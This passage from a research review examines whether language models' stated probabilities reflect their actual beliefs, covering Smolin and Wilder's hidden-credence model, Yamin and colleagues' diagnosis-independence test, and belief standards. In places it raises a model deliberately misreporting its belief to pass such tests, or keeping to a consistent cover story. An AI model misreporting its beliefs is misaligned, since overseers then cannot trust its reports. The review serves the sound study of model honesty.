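The experiment covers 500 cases in each of three domains. Besides the kidney patients, who come from a US health survey, there are transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them, and descriptions of social-science experiments whose results the model has to predict. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model gave 16 separate responses to each case:

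- three judgments of probability: a number, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges;
- one decision with no stated payoffs, such as whether to screen the patient;
- twelve decisions at the four thresholds in the table above, each put in three ways: as a minimum probability, as a bet, and as the relative cost of two kinds of error.

A fifth of the cases, about 100 per domain, formed the test set. For each test case, z was inferred from the three probability judgments and used to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred from the decisions and used to predict the judgments.

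*Concordance* is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, and guessing gives 0.5. For highly capable models, the predictions had a concordance between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' responses (R²). Less capable models were much harder to predict.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted responses to kinds of prompts left out of the fit. They replaced the separate α's and β's with one shared rule, in which the chance of "yes" depends on how far z is above or below the instructed threshold. They fitted this rule to two of the three ways of posing a decision and tested it on the third, or fitted it to two domains and tested it on the other. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and had an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Predictions for weaker models lost much more accuracy, so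 those models' responses had less structure in common across settings.

They also tried giving each case a second hidden number. This would have helped if, say, some patients made a model cautious in its decisions without affecting its probability judgments. But the second number made almost no difference to the predictions for any model in any domain, and neither did replacing the formula for decisions with a more flexible curve.

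For the best models, a single stated probability supplied over 90% of the predictive performance, measured as concordance above the chance level of 0.5. If all the other responses gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86. So asking a strong model sixteen questions reveals little more about its credence than asking it once for a probability. For weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary.

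Weaker models could also seem to contradict themselves even with a coherent z. A model might put an event at 60% and refuse a bet at 2 to 1 in its favor, which is worth taking at any probability above 33.3%. If it accepts that bet only when z is above 0.7, its choices still depend on z, but not in the way the instructions require. Weaker models often required a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described another way. This effect was largely absent in the strongest model.

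Because the stated probabilities set the scale of z, this method can't always separate a distorted report from an unusual preference. If a model always stated half its real credence but followed the thresholds correctly, its fitted thresholds would also be half the instructed ones. The responses would be the same if it stated its real credence but acted at half the instructed threshold.

### One credence or many

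In this experiment, the model reasons afresh before each response, and its reasoning can vary. To measure how much this affects the stated probabilities, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases per domain and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five passages of reasoning about each. They then sampled five stated probabilities after each passage. Typically, about half of the variation among the 25 probabilities for a case came from differences between the passages.

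This is a share of the variation within a case, so it doesn't measure how large that variation is. If the 25 answers had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the passages would account for a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the remaining differences between answers that followed the same passage would also account for about 7.

The result makes it less clear whether "the model's credence" belongs to the trained model or to an *instance*, meaning the model together with the text it has read and written so far. One instance might reason to a 10% probability for a patient and another to 25%, and each might then act consistently on its own figure. Smolin and Wilder tested this by collecting all sixteen responses after each of 20 passages per case. Responses that followed the same passage generally predicted one another better than responses that followed different passages.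 But responses that followed different passages still predicted one another to some extent, so instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs.

A z inferred from sixteen separate conversations is therefore closer to the model's central tendency than to the credence of any one instance. It is suitable for predicting what the model will usually do. But to decide whether a particular statement was a lie, we need to know what the instance that made it believed, and neutral questions in a new conversation, as in MASK, may elicit a different belief. Even a single instance may not have an exact credence, since about half of the variation remained when the earlier reasoning was the same.

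### When a decision tells more than the report

Yamin and colleagues return to using the true outcome. They ask a model for the probability that a patient is ill and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability is the model's whole belief about the illness, the diagnosis shouldn't add any information about whether the patient is ill.

For example, suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 60 of them have it, so its reports look perfectly calibrated. But the model diagnoses heart disease in 100 of these patients, of whom 45 have it, and clears the other 100, of whom 15 have it. Its diagnoses partly separate the sick patients from the healthy ones, while its reports are the same for everyone, so the model seems to have used information that it left out of the 30%.

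The formal argument assumes an agent that is nearly rational. Let θ be the true state (ill or healthy), x the evidence about the patient and b the agent's belief about θ. The agent picks the probability qₐ of each action a to maximize

Σₐ qₐ · (expected utility of a, given b) − C(q),

where C is a penalty that allows for some randomness in its choices. The utility of an action can depend on whether the patient is ill, but not on any other detail of x. The proposition is that a and θ are then independent given b. It follows in three steps:

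1. The evidence affects the expected utilities only through b.
2. Two patients with the same b therefore have the same chance of each diagnosis.
3. The agent doesn't observe θ directly, so among patients with the same b, the ill and the healthy receive each diagnosis at the same rate.

Conversely, if the diagnosis still carries information about θ after we know the stated probability, then the stated probability is not the belief of any agent of this kind, whatever its utilities.

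Yamin and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout in four medical settings, with 200 cases in each and five repetitions per case. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. A statistical test rejected independence in all 16 combinations of model and setting. To measure the size of the violations, the researchers predicted illness from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error, averaged over the four models. (In the example above, the reduction would be 10.7%.)

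| Setting | Average reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| Structural heart disease | 16.3% |
| Crying infants (colic) | 5.2% |
| Fever in children | 2.1% |
| Diabetes | 7.7% |

The diabetes figure comes almost entirely from Llama, since the other three models had reductions below 1%. The average reduction across the four settings was 15.2% for Llama and 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations of model and setting. For DeepSeek on crying infants, adding the action made the predictions worse. So the evidence that reports leave something out is strong for heart disease and for Llama, but weaker elsewhere.

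Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not restore independence. This fits the example with 200 patients, where the reports are already calibrated and the problem is that one number covers two different groups.

A report can also pass the independence test without being a belief. An agent that states random numbers and acts at random will pass. An agent whose report happens to equal the exact probability of illness given the evidence will also pass, even if the report had no influence on its decision, because a decision based on that evidence can't add any information about the illness beyond what the report already gives.

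Yamin and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that choices must shift toward the actions that suit illness as the stated probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met it, six were consistent with a weaker version, and one, Llama on fever, violated it. If both conditions hold, some nearly rational agent with that belief would produce the same data. They compare passing to failing to falsify the report, and note that a sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting its belief.

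### From better predictions to a missing belief

The independence test uses accuracy to check whether a model's stated probability expresses its whole belief. If the model's other responses improve a prediction of the truth that already uses the stated probability, then the stated probability left out part of the belief. But the combined prediction may not be the model's belief either, and even the conclusion that something was left out depends on how the model chose its other responses.

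The assumption that utilities ignore the details of the case is especially important. Suppose a model ignores age when estimating a patient's risk, but follows a guideline that recommends screening older people. Older people are ill more often, so the model's decisions will predict illness better than its reports do. Yet it may have no belief that age matters. Yamin and colleagues know that choice data can't separate this case from a hidden belief, and they choose to count any such information as part of the belief.

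That choice is harder to defend for clue prompts, which ask about details of a case instead of its label. A model that says a comment asks the reader to subscribe is describing the comment, not choosing an action whose value depends on whether the comment is spam. Its answer can help predict spam even if its stated probability of spam fully expresses its belief about whether the comment is spam.

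A violation can also arise because the report and the decision come from separate conversations. In the worked example where prompts share the model's own answer B, a single "yes" is correct 74% of the time. That figure rises to 79% if a second conversation also returns "yes" and falls to 50% if it returns "no". The model conceals nothing in either conversation, but the second answer reduces the squared error by 6.6% because it averages out some of the random variation. This is a larger reduction than the average for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

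The medical experiment had random variation of this kind. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same request for a probability, the answers had an average standard deviation of nearly 10 percentage points. They could reduce the effect of this variation by averaging the five reports on each case before testing whether the action adds anything. They could also ask for the report and the decision after the same passage of reasoning, as Smolin and Wilder did in their branching experiment. If the violation persisted, it would be much better evidence that the model's report left something out.

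### Is z a belief?

Smolin and Wilder assume that responses are conditionally independent given z, just as a simple label model assumes that votes are independent given the label. The second hidden number partly tests this assumption, since adding it should have improved the predictions if the responses shared another strong influence. But like the independence checks for label models, this test can't identify the shared variable. If the model kept to the same cover story in all sixteen responses, z would measure its commitment to that story.

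They also check whether their estimate of z leaves out information about the true outcome. For each decision, they compare how often the event occurs in "yes" and "no" cases with the same estimated z, and weight the difference by how mixed the decisions are. They then divide the result by the overall frequency of the event. In the example with 200 patients, this measure would be 25%. For the most capable models, it averaged below 5%.

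This is a good result, though a small percentage can correspond to a noticeable gap. About 18% of the kidney patients had the disease. If the decisions were evenly split, a score of 5% would mean that the illness rates of "yes" and "no" patients differed by nearly 4 percentage points. In Werewolf, where the event was more common, the same score would mean a difference of nearly 10 points. The estimate of z also uses the decision under test, so it may already include some of the information that the decision would otherwise add.

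A more serious objection is that z may describe the case rather than the model. All sixteen prompts about a patient include the same profile. If it shows that he is old and has diabetes, any competent model will give a higher probability and recommend screening more often. The responses would then agree because the patient is visibly at risk, and z would measure visible risk.

The risk visible in the profiles can't fully explain the consistency, because the weaker models were given the same profiles and were much less consistent. The branching experiment also supports this, since responses about the same patient were more similar when they followed the same passage of reasoning. But the experiment included only two models, and every later response could draw on the text of the shared passage.

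A more direct control would use other models. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used this control for a related question, whether models can predict their own behavior. They measured how often each model did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, across nine evaluations. When models saw the exact test questions and predicted their own rates, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with the measured rates. The average behavior of the other models, which required no information about the model being predicted, had a correlation of 0.53.

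Smolin and Wilder report no control of this kind. They could infer z from one model's responses and use it to predict another's. If that worked as well as using the model's own z, their results would give little reason to think z measures anything particular to the model. The model could still have a belief, since two models can reach the same belief from the same evidence. Cases where models disagree would be the most informative, but some tasks may have few of them. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in capability scores was specific to a model, compared with about 97% on tests of whether agents follow policies.

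Finally, a sceptic can accept every prediction and still deny that the model believes anything. Smolin and Wilder concede this but reply that z relates to decisions in the simple ways that decision theory requires of a belief, and that it predicts responses to unfamiliar prompts. They conclude that evaluations that rely on the idea of belief are more likely to work.

Whether that is enough depends on what a credence is. Keeling and Street distinguish a behaviorist reading from a mentalist one. On the behaviorist reading, credences are formal constructs that we derive from an agent's choices, so a z that predicts choices this well is close to being a credence by definition. On the mentalist reading, credences are real mental states that help to cause behavior. The predictions are then only indirect evidence, because something other than a mental state could produce the same pattern.

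### Accuracy among four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for calling something inside a language model belief-like. Each is a matter of degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly correct on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it stays consistent when we reword, negate or combine statements.
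- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. We have to assume the speaker is usually right about whether it is raining, but we need not assume this about monetary policy. A model can therefore meet the accuracy standard and still have many false beliefs.

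Accuracy alone can't identify a belief, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by most Westerners, coincide with truth on any practical set of test questions. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", because they had learned something that matched the truth only on the original kind of sentence.

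These standards are for internal representations, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behavior alone can reveal stable beliefs. The standards still help show which parts of the case for z are strong. The case is strongest on uniformity, since one rule predicted decisions in three very different domains. It is also fairly strong on use, because z predicts what the model decides. But Herrmann and Levinstein look for stronger evidence of use, such as changing the representation and checking whether the output changes accordingly. This isn't possible with a number inferred only from responses.

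Models may also make less use of their reported beliefs in longer tasks. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which gpt-oss-20b, moving around a grid, correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and went that way anyway. These cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. A model making a single decision about a patient has fewer chances to lose track of what it has reported than in a longer task.

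The evidence for z's coherence is incomplete. The strongest models gave consistent answers when the same stakes appeared as a threshold, a bet or a cost, but all sixteen prompts about a case concern a single event, so they don't test whether beliefs about different events fit together. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tested this by asking models for related forecasts about stocks and looking for sets of bets that would make money whatever happened. With GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts, such bets earned at least 0.1% of the stake on 48 of 100 stock-days, far more than rounding could explain.

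Yamin and colleagues found a similar problem in medicine. A patient's overall probability of illness should equal the average of the probabilities for each value of an unknown attribute, weighted by how likely each value is. The models often broke this rule, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily follow it well.

Accuracy had no role in estimating z. The check on leftover information shows only that the decisions add little to what z already implies about the outcome, which could be true even if z were badly miscalibrated. Scoring a prompt ensemble against a benchmark measures accuracy directly, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the combined answer or whether that answer fits with the model's other answers.

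Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also change in a reasonable way as new evidence arrives. We can't tell from a single z whether a model's beliefs would do so. If we start with no idea how biased a coin is, one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a probability of 0.5 that the next toss is heads. After one more head, the probability rises to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second.

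Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested nine open-weight models on problems of this kind. They measured how many new tosses would carry as much weight as a model's existing belief. For an ideal reasoner, this is the number of tosses it has already seen. After a full record of 64 tosses, the figure ranged from 20 to 53 across the models. After a summary giving only the counts, it ranged from 9 to 151, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the figures for both formats were between 58 and 67. Two models with the same z for a patient could therefore react very differently to the next test result, and none of the sixteen prompts would reveal the difference.
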